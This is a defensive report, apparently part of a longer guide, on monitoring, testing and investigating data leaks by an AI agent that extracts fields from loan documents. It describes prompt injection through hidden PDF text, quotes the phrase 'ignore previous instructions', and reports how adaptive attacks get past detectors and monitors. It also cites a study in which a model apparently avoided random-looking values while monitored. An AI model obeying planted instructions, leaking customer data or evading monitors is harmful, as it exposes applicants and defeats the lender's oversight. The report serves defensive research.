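Even a complete check can approve the wrong recipient if it identifies recipients only by the name of a service. PromptArmor exploited this weakness in Claude Cowork. The lender would also have to verify the account or address that receives each value.

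## How operators can detect unrelated fields

Some leaks will get past any defences the lender chooses, and Lan and colleagues found that the agent's answer often shows no sign of them. The lender therefore has to record what the agent does between the upload and the delivery.

### What to record

Suppose the credit-scoring partner reports receiving Dana's identity number. The cause could be hidden text, a mistake in the field schema or a model that added the number unprompted. The lender can tell these apart only if it kept the right records at the time.

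| Record | What to store | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Document version | A fingerprint of the file and a pointer to the original | Which exact file did the agent read? |
| Extracted text | An encrypted copy beside the document, with the extractor's name and version | Did the model receive text that the page doesn't show? |
| Fields allowed | The version of the field schema | Did the developer ask for too much? |
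| Fields requested | The field names in each call to the extraction tool | Did the model ask for more? |
| Values returned | Field name, page, position on the page and a fingerprint of the value | Where did the value come from? |
| Tool calls | Tool, order, argument names and fingerprints of the arguments | What did the agent do with the value? |
| Recipients | The full address or account, and the time | Who has the value now? |

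The lender should record values at several points in a run. AgentRaft, a testing system by Lin and colleagues, captures data when a tool first returns it, when other tools process it and when the last tool delivers it. If the identity number is missing from the data captured during processing but appears in the final delivery, the model must have copied it from its own context.

The agent's log can also miss requests that other software makes, such as a browser loading an image. The lender can catch these by logging every outgoing request at the edge of its own network.

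Extracted text is sometimes unavailable because, as Liu and Ming point out, services don't normally show users the text they take from a PDF. If the lender sends whole files to an outside provider, it can't record what the model received. The lender could instead extract the text itself and send only that, which would also keep the extractor's version constant.

Good records also let the lender repeat a run later. Shah (2026) explains in *Causal Agent Replay* that a faithful repeat needs the exact system prompt, tool descriptions and message history from when the model made its decision. It also needs the original tool results, because the customer database may have changed since.

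### Keeping the log from becoming a second leak

A log that contains all this in plain text would hold more private data than any single delivery. The lender can avoid most of the danger by storing a hash of each value instead, which is a fixed-length string that doesn't directly reveal the value.

An ordinary hash doesn't protect an identity number well, because there are only a billion nine-digit numbers. Someone who steals the log could hash them all on an ordinary computer and look for matches. A keyed hash mixes a secret key into the calculation, so the thief can't test guesses if the lender stores the key away from the log. An investigator with the key can still hash Dana's number and search the log for the result.

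Fingerprints match only identical values, so the software should remove spaces and hyphens before hashing. It also has to look for identifiers inside longer text before hashing, since a note that contains an identifier has a different fingerprint from the identifier alone.

The lender can't rerun a document from fingerprints, so it needs the full text. It needs to keep that text in an encrypted store that loan officers and outside monitoring companies can't open, and delete it when it deletes the document. Keeping full text only for flagged runs and a small random sample would reduce the risk further, but the lender might then be unable to investigate a leak reported months later.

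### Signals while the agent runs

The simplest signal is a request for a field outside the allowed list. Ordinary code can detect this by comparing the field names the model requests with the schema for that task. A mismatch is unlikely to be a false alarm, and the lender should log it even if another check blocks the value, because it may be the first sign of an attack. But the comparison can't detect an unrelated number inside a permitted field, or a field that the schema lists by mistake. The signal also disappears if the lender's software prevents the model from requesting extra fields, though that is still the safer design.

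Source grounding takes more work. The extraction tool returns the page and position of each value, and code checks that the value is there. Fu and Fu's software looks first for exact matches, then for matches after standardising the formatting. It also has special rules for types such as dates and prices. Such rules let "30 September 2026" on the page match "2026-09-30" in the field.

Checking that a value appears on the pay slip isn't enough, because the identity number appears there too. If the lender adds a field for Dana's payroll number, code also has to read the label beside the value and reject a number labeled "National ID". Employers word their labels differently, so the lender needs a list of accepted wordings for each field and a person to review labels that aren't on it.

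The code should check the rendered page instead of the extracted text, because a value that exists only in hidden text would otherwise pass. Character recognition is slow on whole pages, but the software only has to read a small area around each of the five values. Reading labels from the rendered page also avoids the reading-order gaps in extracted text.

Source grounding catches invented values, values from another customer's document and digits a model encoded as a false pay figure. But it passes real, correctly labelled values that the task doesn't need. It also works poorly on free text, because an accurate summary, such as a note about Dana's medical leave, may use wording that doesn't appear on the page.

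A third signal is an identifier in the wrong field. Code can search the employer and notes fields for anything formatted like an identity, card or account number. Payroll and invoice numbers will cause some false alarms. Card numbers are easier to recognise because their last digit is a checksum, and about nine in ten random strings of digits fail that check.

Lan and colleagues tried a more general check, which measured how random the characters in a web address looked. It used Shannon entropy, a measure of unpredictability:

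H = −Σ p × log₂(p)

Here p is each character's share of the text. The check blocked values longer than 10 characters with entropy above 4 bits per character, which suits the long random keys that computers use as passwords. It can never flag a string of digits, because the entropy of digits is at most log₂(10) = 3.32 bits per character, when all ten are equally common. A lender that bought a leak detector built for keys would need to add its own patterns for personal data.

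In the test, the agent never tried to send data while this check was on, though it tried in every trial without defences. Lan and colleagues suggest that the model avoided random-looking values when it was monitored. But they describe no way for the model to know about the check, so this result deserves little weight.

### Unexpected tools, documents and destinations

The lender's agent follows nearly the same steps for every application, so code can flag a call to an unusual tool, a document from another application, a look-up of anyone but Dana, or a message to an unfamiliar address. Lin and colleagues suggest comparing each run with a map of the tool sequences the system allows, since a departure from it could indicate an injection.

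*ActGuard* (2026) argues that a fixed plan or list of tools is too rigid for general agents, which must adapt to what they find. Its system has the model predict which tools could plausibly come next. If the model chooses a different tool, the system searches the text the agent has read for whatever prompted the choice. If the model chooses a predicted tool, the system instead searches for text connected to the call's arguments, because an attacker can keep the expected tool and change only the address. The lender's routine is simple enough for a fixed list, but it should also include the check on arguments, because software that records only the tool and the domain can't distinguish an approved upload to the wrong account from a normal one.

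In Lan and colleagues' tests, a list of approved domains blocked the attacker's server in all 30 trials. But they had deliberately given the server a domain that no sensible list would include, and they warn that attackers can send data through trusted sites. They also recommend comparing requests across a session to catch secrets sent in pieces.

None of these signals appears if the agent uses the right tool and contacts the right partner but sends a number hidden in the employer field. The lender needs to check both tools and values because the two checks cover different leaks.

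### Changes in field rates

Some leaks are easier to recognise across thousands of documents than in one. The lender can track how often each field is filled, how long the notes are and how many values that look like identity numbers appear in the wrong fields. A sudden rise in any of these could mean a faulty update or an increase in doctored files.

Suppose the lender normally finds 2 identity-like strings per 10,000 documents, mostly payroll numbers. The count will vary by chance. If the documents are independent, the Poisson distribution gives the probability of finding exactly k strings:

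P(k) = 2ᵏ × e⁻² / k!

The probabilities for 0 to 6 strings add up to 0.9955, so the chance of 7 or more is 0.0045. If the lender processes 10,000 documents a day and investigates whenever the count reaches 7, it should get a false alarm about once every 220 days. The next table shows how often the same threshold would detect a real change.

| What has changed | Expected strings per 10,000 | Chance of 7 or more |
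|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2 | 0.5% |
| An attacker causes one leak | 3 | 3% |
| A faulty update causes ten leaks | 12 | 95% |

Rate monitoring is good at finding broken software but nearly useless against an attacker who submits one file. The lender could lower the threshold to 5, but this would raise the false alarm rate to about 5% per batch. Watching more fields also adds false alarms. If each of 20 fields has a 0.5% chance of a false alarm per batch, the lender would get one about every 11 batches.

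Real documents aren't fully independent. If a large employer redesigns its pay slips and prints the payroll number beside its name, dozens of strings could appear in one day without any leak. Counting separately by employer and document layout would show where the increase came from. The method also misses a leak if the schema has included the identity number since the first day, because the rate never changes.

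### Canary values in invented records

A canary value is a unique invented value planted in data so that its appearance elsewhere proves a leak. The idea predates language models. *PHANTOM* (2026) traces it to the security researcher Spitzner, who described four kinds of bait he called honeytokens: user accounts, files, database records and login credentials.

The lender could add an invented customer, Tomas Velling, to its database and list Harrow Mills as his employer. He has never applied for a loan, so the agent never needs to send his details anywhere. If a doctored pay slip makes the agent look up everyone at Harrow Mills, the results will include Velling's record. Software that searches outgoing data for his identity number can then raise an alarm. The number must have a valid format but belong to no real person. The lender should use a different number in each database and test file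 so that it can trace a leaked number to its source.

The number should be plain text that the lender itself searches for. Some commercial canaries contact their owner's server when someone opens the file, but *Safeguarding LLMs Against Misuse and AI-Driven Malware Using Steganographic Canaries* (2026) notes that this fails when a service removes active content. Services that feed files to language models typically remove such content.

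Canaries can also protect passwords and keys. *Caught in the Act(ivation)* (2026) describes a prototype in which only the software that runs the tools can reach the real credentials, while the model's context contains fakes. An attacker who persuades the model to reveal its password receives a fake one and triggers the alarm. The prototype doesn't cover credentials passed in structured tool arguments. Most data leaves the lender's agent through these arguments, so the lender would have to search them separately.

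This substitution doesn't work for Dana's identity number, because the model has to read her real pay slip. Operators can also miss a canary if the model encodes it or splits it between fields. Finding one is strong evidence of a leak, but finding none is much weaker evidence of safety.

### Planted documents

The lender can upload its own test files to find out what would happen in an attack. A good example is Liu and Ming's test set, which has 25 one-page PDFs, one for each gap they confirmed. Each PDF contains a unique, harmless string. If the string reaches the extracted text, the lender knows which gap let it through. A second set of more realistic documents tests whether the same gaps change a model's answer.

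The lender should also test separately whether hidden text reaches the model and whether the model follows instructions. The first test would use a file containing only a canary in hidden text. The second would use a file containing a harmless instruction, such as to return a canary in the employer field. Without the first test, the lender could conclude that the model resisted an instruction it never received.

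Test files can look like ordinary documents. Liu and Ming moved 14 of their gaps into an existing PDF without changing how its first page looked, and for each gap at least one of six extraction programs recovered the planted string. They have published their test set, so the lender doesn't have to build every file itself. It does have to send the files through its real upload route, because results vary between programs. Adobe's desktop program and its online extraction service, for example, exposed different gaps.

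A full set of tests covers each place where an instruction can arrive and each way a value can leave. If the lender tests six places (hidden text, replaced text, metadata, a photograph, a visible note and a payment reference) and four ways out (an extra field, a permitted field, another customer's record and an outgoing request), it would have 24 combinations to cover. The tests should also include very long files, because a service may switch from reading images to extracting text with long files.

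Each planted file needs a matching control with the instruction removed. If the canary appears in the output for both, the instruction isn't the cause. The lender should also test ordinary pay slips with invented identity numbers and no instructions, to measure how often the agent leaks data unprompted.

### AgentRaft's automated search

An agent with dozens of tools has too many possible routes for a person to list. AgentRaft automates the search for accidental leaks in four steps:

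1. It compares the data types that tools return and accept, and a language model judges which pairs of tools could sensibly work together. The result is a map called a call graph.
2. It finds every path from a tool that retrieves data to a tool that sends data out, and writes user requests meant to make the agent follow each path.
3. It runs the agent with invented data, marks everything the user didn't ask to send and tracks where the marked data goes.
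4. Three language models vote on whether the recipient needed each marked item, with guidance based on European, Californian and Chinese privacy law.

Lin and colleagues define over-exposed data with set notation:

over-exposed = (sent \ (needed ∪ requested)) ∩ retrieved

The backslash means "except for". Suppose the look-up tool retrieves a customer's name, pay, account number and identity number. The loan officer asks the agent to send the name and pay, and the partner's system also needs the account number. If the agent sends all four, only the identity number is over-exposed. A value that the model reproduced from its training data wouldn't count, because no tool retrieved it.

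The researchers tested four agents of their own, running on GPT-5.1, for office work, software development, social media and data analysis. Together, the agents had only 121 functions, drawn from a collection of 6,675 real tools. AgentRaft tried five requests on each of 608 paths and counted a path as leaking if any of the five leaked. It found leaks on 347 paths (57%), and 38% of individual requests leaked.

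The paper also reports that, in the requests that leaked, 65% of transmitted fields were over-exposed, or sent unnecessarily. This percentage doesn't apply to everything the agents sent.

Voting seems to work better than using one model. On a sample from the office agent, GPT-4.1 alone wrongly flagged 32 necessary fields, while the three-model vote flagged 4. The sample contained only requests that AgentRaft had already linked to a leak, so it can't measure how many leaking requests the system missed.

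The claim of nearly complete coverage needs similar caution. With 150 requests, AgentRaft found 93 of the office agent's 94 leaking paths, while randomly written requests judged by the same vote found 11. But AgentRaft's own full run had also found 94 leaking paths. The test therefore appears to show that AgentRaft can find its own results again in about half an hour, not that it finds 99% of all leaks.

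The lender's agent has only four tools, so a developer could list the paths by hand. The lender would benefit more from AgentRaft's check of whether each transmitted field was necessary, which ordinary extraction tests skip. AgentRaft's tests had no attacker, so a clean result would not show how the agent handles doctored files.

### What 300 clean trials prove

Suppose the lender runs 300 trials of one kind and sees no leak. The true leak rate could still be above zero, because rare leaks may not appear in 300 attempts. If each trial has an independent probability p of leaking, the chance of seeing none is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. Setting this to 5% gives the highest rate that the result leaves reasonably possible:

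(1 − p)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) = 0.0099

The lender can say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 1%, but a rate just under 1% could still produce nearly 1,000 leaks in 100,000 similar documents. The lender would need about 3,000 clean trials to show that the rate is below 0.1%.

The result also applies only to the kind of test the lender ran. If all 300 files had white text asking for an extra field, the lender has learned nothing about photographs, visible notes or instructions to email a record. Testing each of the 24 combinations 300 times would take 7,200 runs. The tests also provide little evidence about an attacker who keeps changing the wording until something works.

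The lender gets better evidence from testing 300 different files than from testing one file 300 times. Most of Liu and Ming's attacks worked nearly every time or not at all, so repeating one file would mainly confirm whether that file's attack works. The files can vary in layout, employer, and the wording and position of the instruction.

Small tests also leave wide uncertainty when most runs succeed. Liu and Ming ran each combination ten times and calculated that ten successes out of ten are consistent with a true success rate from 72% to 100%. For eight out of ten, the range is 49% to 94%.

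A control test also has to be able to produce a false alarm. By the calculation above, Lan and colleagues' 120 clean runs with harmless pages show only that the false alarm rate is below about 2.5%. More importantly, the harmless pages presumably didn't contain the attacker's address, so the agent could not have contacted the server by accident. The lender's monitor would watch all outgoing requests, so it would have many more chances to raise a false alarm.

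### Telling an attack from an accident

When the lender finds Dana's identity number in the wrong place, it can test whether her pay slip caused the leak. It can run the agent on the file several times as received, then several times with only the text visible on the page, and compare the extracted fields and tool calls.

Each version needs more than one run, because models can give different answers to the same input. Shah explains that a service's output can vary even at temperature 0, the setting meant to remove randomness, because its calculations change slightly with the number of requests it processes together. He therefore compares how often an outcome occurs across many reruns. The table gives some possible results for ten runs of each version.

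| Leaks, file as received | Leaks, visible text only | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| 9 of 10 | 0 of 10 | Text that the page doesn't show probably caused the leak |
| 9 of 10 | 9 of 10 | The cause is a visible instruction, the schema or the model's own behaviour |
| 3 of 10 | 1 of 10 | The lender needs more runs |

If the hidden text had no effect and nine of the 20 runs leaked, all nine would fall in the first group only about once in 17,000 comparisons. A difference at least as large as three leaks against one would occur by chance about 29% of the time.

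The visible-only version should be text from character recognition, not an image of the page. Models tend to follow instructions less often when they appear in images, so the model could ignore a visible instruction in the image, and the lender could wrongly conclude that hidden text had caused the leak. Character recognition can also change a result by misreading a word. To check for this, the lender can run a clean pay slip with the same layout through the same process.

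*ReplayRCA* (2026) uses a similar control when searching for the step where an agent went wrong. It restores a recorded run, replaces one action and lets the agent continue, then repeats the process with the agent's original action as a placebo. Without the placebo, an investigator could mistake ordinary variation between runs for the effect of the new action.

The lender must simulate all tools during these reruns, or the agent might email the customer records again. The lender can do this by returning the recorded results for earlier calls and blocking any new ones.

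A difference between the two versions doesn't prove bad intent. Many scanners add an invisible layer of recognised text to make documents searchable, and an error in that layer could affect the result, so someone still has to read the hidden text.

### When the instruction is visible

The comparison can't detect visible instructions, because they remain in both versions. A visible line that lists the identity number as a required field would cause a leak in nine of ten runs with either version, as would a mistake in the schema. The lender then has to change something other than the hidden text.

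*MELON* (2025) instead reruns the agent with the user's request masked and compares the tool calls with those in the original run. If the agent sends email to the same false payroll address in both runs, the instruction probably came from the document. The calls must match because a model with no other task may follow planted text that it would otherwise ignore. This method should work well for a plain command to send an email, but it may miss an instruction that depends on the original task, such as a claim that the extraction requires another field.

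*AgentSentry* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) takes the opposite approach. It keeps the user's request, removes the instructions from the suspect text and checks whether the agent still proposes the same action. In tests on AgentDojo, no attacks succeeded, but the system wrongly flagged 2% to 5% of harmless cases, depending on the model. It runs while the agent works, but at that rate the lender would get thousands of false alarms from 100,000 pay slips. The comparison seems more useful for runs that another signal has already flagged.

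Other methods look for the passage responsible for a bad output. *TracLLM* (2025) traces the output to the texts in the model's context that caused it. *PromptLocate* (2025) finds injected text after an attack, and its tests include identifying product reviews that someone had contaminated to change a summary. In a case study in *The Why Behind the Action* (2026), a similar analysis linked a leaked postal address to instructions in an email the agent had read. This analysis gives investigators the short passage they need to read, but one case doesn't establish how reliable it is.

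The lender may also want to know when the agent went wrong. Shah points out that the agent usually decides on a harmful action at an earlier step than the one where it carries the action out. He reruns the agent from each step to find the last one at which a new decision would still have changed the outcome. If a planted instruction works nearly every time, though, new decisions change little and the method may find no such step. The lender can then use Shah's software to replace the document's text at the step being rerun.

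Shah tested the method on simulated cases with known causes, so its accuracy on real leaks is uncertain. Asking a language model to read the log looks worse, since the best such attempt on a benchmark he cites identified the right step only about 14% of the time.

### The first response

The lender shouldn't wait for these tests before acting. It should first stop deliveries that could contain the same kind of data, including queued messages. If the agent may have followed an instruction, the lender should also suspend the agent's look-up and messaging tools and replace any passwords or keys that were in its context. Loan officers can process urgent applications by hand.

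Next, the lender should preserve the original file. Resaving a PDF can change its structure and remove the evidence, so investigators should work on copies and use the fingerprint to confirm that the original hasn't changed. They also need to suspend automatic deletion of the prompt, extracted text, tool results and network logs. They should preserve the model and extractor versions too, since an update could make the leak impossible to reproduce. After the investigation, the lender can add a version of the file with invented data to the planted documents.

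The lender should then search for similar documents. Identical files are easy to find by fingerprint, but an attacker can avoid a match by changing one character, so investigators can also search for the same hidden phrase, unusual file structure, uploader or destination address. They should include old applications, especially if the agent can search earlier uploads. They shouldn't assume that the uploader is the attacker, since Dana uploaded the fraudster's pay slip in good faith.

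The recipient log shows where the values went. The lender also has to trace each value beyond the first delivery, because the partner may have copied it to its own suppliers and a monitoring company may have logged it. The lender can ask known recipients to delete the data and confirm the deletion in writing. If the recipient is an attacker, the lender should assume that the data is permanently exposed.

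Finally, the lender has to decide whom to notify. The GDPR currently requires an organisation to report a personal data breach to its regulator without undue delay, and where feasible within 72 hours of becoming aware of it, unless the breach is unlikely to put people at risk. If the risk to people is high, the organisation must also tell them. Accidental disclosure counts as a breach, so the duty applies even if there was no attacker. The lender can report what it knows before finishing its reruns and add details later.

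If the agent sent Dana's whole bank statement, the lender also has to consider the risk to the other people named on it, who may not be applicants.

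## How common attacks are and whether defences survive a determined attacker

The value of each of the three approaches to prevention depends on what causes leaks and how well models can resist attacks. Stopping planted instructions is worth most if attackers cause many leaks and models can learn to resist those instructions. Limiting access makes sense if a determined attacker will eventually get past any model. Checking each value matters most if most leaks are accidents. Researchers have gathered evidence on how often people plant instructions and how well defences work, but little of it comes from document extraction.

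### Instructions found on the public web

In April 2026, the security company Forcepoint published Sewani's *10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild*, which describes ten injected instructions from live websites. One was meant to obtain a secret API key (a password that programs use), another to make an agent send $5,000 through PayPal, and a third to make a coding agent delete files. Several were meant only to promote the site or to stop a model from discussing it.

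Sewani concludes that attackers are actively using prompt injection, but he documents no case in which an agent obeyed. Some of the ten may not be serious attacks. The text with the request for the API key also mentioned a "flag", the usual name for the hidden answer in a hacking contest, and another was labelled "AI funnies".

Larger scans also found few attempts at theft. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* covered 1.2 billion web addresses and confirmed 15,387 injections. Only 13 were attempts to obtain data, nine targeting the operator's instructions to the model and four targeting other secrets. More than half of all the injections were meant to make the model produce garbage, and about a quarter were instructions not to reuse personal or copyrighted material. Many injections therefore seem to come from site owners who want AI systems to leave their pages alone. In Common Crawl,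 the public web archive used to estimate prevalence, about 8 pages per million contained an injection.

Google searched the same archive and also found few injections aimed at stealing data, none of them advanced. Injections it classed as malicious rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. Google doesn't give the counts, so the rise could be from a very low base.

*Fooling AI Agents*, a March 2026 report by Unit 42, the research team at Palo Alto Networks, describes a scam advertisement containing hidden instructions for an AI reviewer to approve it. Unit 42 knows of no confirmed case in which such instructions fooled an AI ad reviewer in real use.

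Sewani found the same wording on several sites and suspects organised tooling. In the larger study, 54 templates accounted for 95% of injections, but people copying a well-known phrase from a blog would produce the same pattern. According to Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild*, neither Google nor Forcepoint found evidence of sophisticated, coordinated campaigns.

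All these counts could be too low. Google, Forcepoint and the 1.2-billion-address study searched for known phrases such as "ignore previous instructions", so they would miss an instruction that reads like a routine payroll note. A website can also show an injection only to AI agents and hide it from the archive's crawler. Web scans also can't cover private emails or uploaded documents, which is a more important gap for the lender.

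### Hidden text in 196,682 CVs

The best evidence on business documents comes from recruitment. *Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) examined 196,682 real CVs collected by hireEZ, a recruitment software company. About 1% contained hidden text meant to influence the screening software. That is more than 1,000 times the rate for web pages, perhaps because applicants have an obvious reason to influence the screening.

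More than 90% of the hidden passages contained no instruction and instead added data, such as a list of skills in white text. A detector that looks for commands could easily miss these, and Zhang and colleagues found that general-purpose injection detectors worked poorly on CVs. They built two detectors. One finds text that is tiny, faint or the same colour as the page and uses a language model to judge whether it seems deliberately hidden. The other uses a model to compare the page image with the extracted text and identify what appears only in the text.

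If 100,000 loan documents followed the same pattern, about 1,000 would contain hidden text and fewer than 100 would contain a hidden instruction. That is still more than the ten injected files in the earlier screening example. But the applicants in this study wanted to promote themselves, not steal other people's records. The loan equivalent would be an applicant committing fraud by hiding a higher salary in a pay slip.

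None of these studies documents a completed theft through a business document. The staged attacks on Copilot, Notion and Cowork show only that such a theft is possible. At least one accidental failure is confirmed to have affected real customers. Copilot processed confidential emails, although Microsoft said nobody saw anything they weren't allowed to see.

### Three kinds of number

Comparing these counts with laboratory results can't show which kind of leak is more common, because they measure different things. A count of injections shows how many exist, but not how many agents read them. A laboratory success rate shows how often an injection works once an agent has read it. An over-disclosure rate usually comes from tasks that researchers chose because they contained private data, and it can count a leak even when the recipient is trustworthy.

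In two laboratory tests, the success rate of injections depended heavily on the setup. Gibney's *An Invisible HTML Payload Silently Hijacked Every Email Summarizer Run* tested hidden text on an email summariser with no safeguards, and it worked every time. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* tested 13 models by having them summarise pages containing 100 of the injections found in that study. When the models received the pages as plain text, they followed the injected text in 3.9% of runs, and small models did so in 8%. With the HTML code included, the overall rate fell to 1.1%, partly because the code showed that the text was hidden and partly because some models couldn't handle the longer input. The lender's software converts PDFs to plain text, so its agent is closer to the riskier plain-text case.

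To compare attacks with accidents, the lender would need all the terms in two formulas:

leaks from attacks = documents × share with an instruction to steal data × chance that it works

leaks from accidents = documents × chance of an accidental leak

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 10 of 100,000 documents contain an instruction to steal data and each instruction has a 10% chance of working. The lender should expect one leak from an attack. If the agent also accidentally leaks an unneeded value in 0.1% of documents, the lender should expect 100 accidental leaks. But the single attack might take 5,000 customers' records, while each accident might send one identity number to a partner under contract.

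The evidence suggests that accidental leaks are more common than attacks, because nobody has to plant anything for them to happen and instructions to steal data are rare wherever researchers have looked. It doesn't show that accidents do more harm. Incident reports could settle the question if they gave the number of documents processed, the number of leaks, the cause of each, who received the data and how many people it concerned. The number of documents is needed to calculate a rate, and the cause is needed to tell an attack, such as a doctored pay slip, from an accident, such as a mistake in the field schema.

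Operators should also report how they found each leak. A well-made attack leaves no sign in the agent's answer, so counting attacks from complaints would miss some. Operators could examine a random sample of runs, but this works much better for accidental leaks than for attacks. If an attacker succeeds in only one run in 100,000, the operator would need to sample about 300,000 runs to be reasonably sure of including a successful attack. Canary values and records of outgoing requests are more practical for finding rare attacks.

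If accidents cause most of the harm, the lender should prioritise value checks and a shorter field schema, because a model that resists every planted command would still leak data by accident. If attacks cause most of it, the lender needs to know whether its defences will hold against someone trying to break them.

### What changes when the attacker knows the defence

In a fixed test, the developer runs a list of prewritten attacks and reports the share that succeed. In an adaptive test, the attacker knows how the defence works, sees the result of each attempt and revises the next one. A classifier that blocks all 100 injections on a fixed list has an attack success rate of 0% on that test, but an attacker may still get past it by rewriting a single injection until the classifier accepts it.

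In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 published defences using attacks adapted to each one. Some of the defences were meant to stop users from obtaining harmful content and others to stop prompt injection. Attack success rates in the original evaluations were near zero for most of the defences, but the adapted attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12.

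Defences of every type in the test failed. Spotlighting (Microsoft's method of marking text) and repeating the user's request each let through as little as 1% of AgentDojo's fixed attacks, but over 95% of adaptive ones. A model trained to resist injections let through 2% of fixed attacks and 96% of adaptive ones. PromptGuard, Meta's classifier, failed more than 90% of the time. MELON, which reruns the agent with the user's request masked, failed 76% of the time against attackers who didn't know about it and 95% against those who did. If a lender used MELON to investigate a leak, a clean result would therefore not prove that no attack took place.

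Nasr and colleagues also ran a public competition with more than 500 participants. On a selected set of scenarios, automated attacks succeeded 69% of the time, while in each scenario at least one participant succeeded.

These attackers had unusual advantages. They had large computing budgets, and when they attacked a classifier automatically they could see its confidence score, which the lender wouldn't show applicants. Nasr and colleagues say they wanted to know whether each defence could be broken, not how much it would cost. But the human participants succeeded with limited information, and a fraudster can practise on a private copy of any classifier that its developer has published.

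The result is strong evidence against relying on the first approach alone. It provides much less evidence about the other two, because none of the 12 defences removed the agent's tools or applied fixed rules to outgoing data. They all depended on a model behaving as intended or on software recognising an attack.

### Tests since then

*AutoDojo* (2026) tested ten defences against an adaptive attacker that makes only a few attempts. PIGuard, a classifier built to detect injections, blocked every fixed attack on GPT-4o mini but let through 28% of adaptive ones. Nasr and colleagues had reached a 71% success rate against PIGuard with a different model and a stronger attacker, so an adaptive success rate means little unless the tester also states the attacker's effort. Some defences in *AutoDojo* still gave protection, especially those that restrict the system around the model.

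That is encouraging for supporters of limiting access, but systems that limit access have had less of this kind of testing. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) notes that researchers have also judged defences that control an agent's actions mostly on fixed benchmarks, and calls current confidence in them premature. It repeats and extends an adaptive test run by the developers of Progent, one such system.

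The warning is reasonable, but no wording can make an agent send an email if it has no email tool. An attacker has to look for a mistake in the design instead, such as a tool that a developer forgot to label as untrusted, an approved address that anyone can use, or a pay field with room for an identity number. Tests of CaMeL and FIDES should therefore include people who search for such mistakes as well as people who reword instructions.

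*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) reports the most favourable result for outgoing checks. The researchers built an attacker that revised its methods over hundreds of rounds and used it on nine defence configurations. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. A filter in ordinary code checked each response before delivery and let through no secrets in 15,000 attacks.

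Filtering would be harder for the lender, which has to recognise whatever private details appear in a stranger's bank statement. The researchers could know exactly what to search for because they had placed the secrets in the system themselves. The result supports putting the check in code, but it doesn't show that such a check can detect every private value.

Newer models also resist attacks better. Claude Opus 5 withstood adaptive attackers in most of Anthropic's coding scenarios, even without added safeguards, while most of the defences that Nasr and colleagues tested on older models failed. The tests differ too much for a direct comparison, but training has probably made attacks harder without making them impossible.

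### Simple firewalls and weak benchmarks

A defence can also look good because the test is poor. Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues (2025), in *Indirect Prompt Injections*, ask whether simple firewalls are enough or researchers need stronger benchmarks. They placed two language-model filters between an agent and its tools. The Minimizer removes unneeded data from a tool call before it runs. The Sanitizer rewrites whatever the tool returns, leaving out anything that looks like an instruction.

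On AgentDojo, attacks succeeded 58% of the time against an unprotected agent running on GPT-4o. The Sanitizer reduced that to zero, while the share of tasks the agent completed when not under attack fell from 83% to 74%. The Minimizer alone reduced successful attacks to 18%, mostly by removing personal data that an attacker wanted. This supports the case for value checks, which their supporters have mainly tested on accidental leaks. Many of the attacks that still succeeded may not have aimed to take data, and a value check isn't designed to stop those.

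Bhagwatkar and colleagues did not conclude that they had solved prompt injection. They examined the benchmarks and found serious faults:

- Agent Security Bench added the attacker's tools to the agent's selection even if the agent hadn't chosen them, then counted any use of those tools as a successful attack. When the researchers let the agent choose its own tools, the success rate fell from about 70% to 9.25%.
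- Some AgentDojo attacks overwrote information the agent needed, such as the amounts on a bill. The agent then failed its task even if it ignored the attack. After the researchers fixed this and some overly strict scoring, the share of tasks completed under attack rose from 61% to 72%.
- InjecAgent, a third benchmark, doesn't measure whether the agent completes its work, so a defence that blocked everything would get a perfect score.

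These faults can make agents look more vulnerable or safer than they are. The researchers then tested the Sanitizer on AgentDojo's Slack tasks, moving to a more sophisticated kind of attack whenever the previous one failed. The last kind used a language model that was given information about the defence and ten rounds to improve its attack. By the end, attacks had succeeded in 30% of cases. PromptArmor, a detector that shares its name with the security firm, did worse.

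| Defence | Success of fixed attacks | Success of adaptive attacks | Tested by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | as low as 1% | over 95% | Nasr and colleagues |
| Model trained against injections | 2% | 96% | Nasr and colleagues |
| PIGuard | 0% | 28% | *AutoDojo* |
| Sanitizer | 0% | 30% | Bhagwatkar and colleagues |
| PromptArmor detector | 8% | 75.5% | Bhagwatkar and colleagues |

The rows can't be used to rank the defences because the attackers, models and tasks differed, but within each row the fixed test gave a far better result than the adaptive one. Bhagwatkar and colleagues describe the Sanitizer as comparatively robust. That is fair compared with the PromptArmor detector, but a lender could hardly accept a 30% success rate for attempts to reach its customer database.

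### Why repeated tries matter

Even a much lower rate can be dangerous if the attacker can keep trying. Suppose each doctored pay slip has a 1% chance of making the lender's agent leak. The chance that one fails is 0.99, so the chance that 100 independent tries all fail is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. The attacker therefore has about a 63% chance of at least one success:

chance of at least one success = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

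Here p is the chance of success on each try and n is the number of tries.

| Chance per try | 10 tries | 100 tries | 1,000 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 1% | 10% |
| 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 63% |
| 1% | 10% | 63% | over 99.9% |

A lender faces the same total risk from 100 fraudsters who each submit one file as from one fraudster who submits 100.

Real attempts are often not independent. Suppose 1% of possible wordings always work and the rest never do. An attacker who sends the same wording 100 times has only a 1% chance of success, because every attempt gives the same result. The formula overstates the danger in that case, but understates it if the attacker learns from each failure and improves the next attempt.

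The lender can also interrupt the series. Suppose it has a 5% chance of noticing each failed attempt and then blocks the attacker for good. On any try, the attacker succeeds with probability 0.01 and fails and gets caught with probability 0.99 × 0.05 = 0.0495. The chance of succeeding before getting caught is:

0.01 / (0.01 + 0.0495) = 17%

A detector that misses 95% of failed attempts would reduce the attacker's chance from 63% to about 17%. This is a good reason to keep imperfect screening, as long as the lender acts on the attempts it detects. The benefit shrinks if the attacker can return under a new identity or practise elsewhere first.

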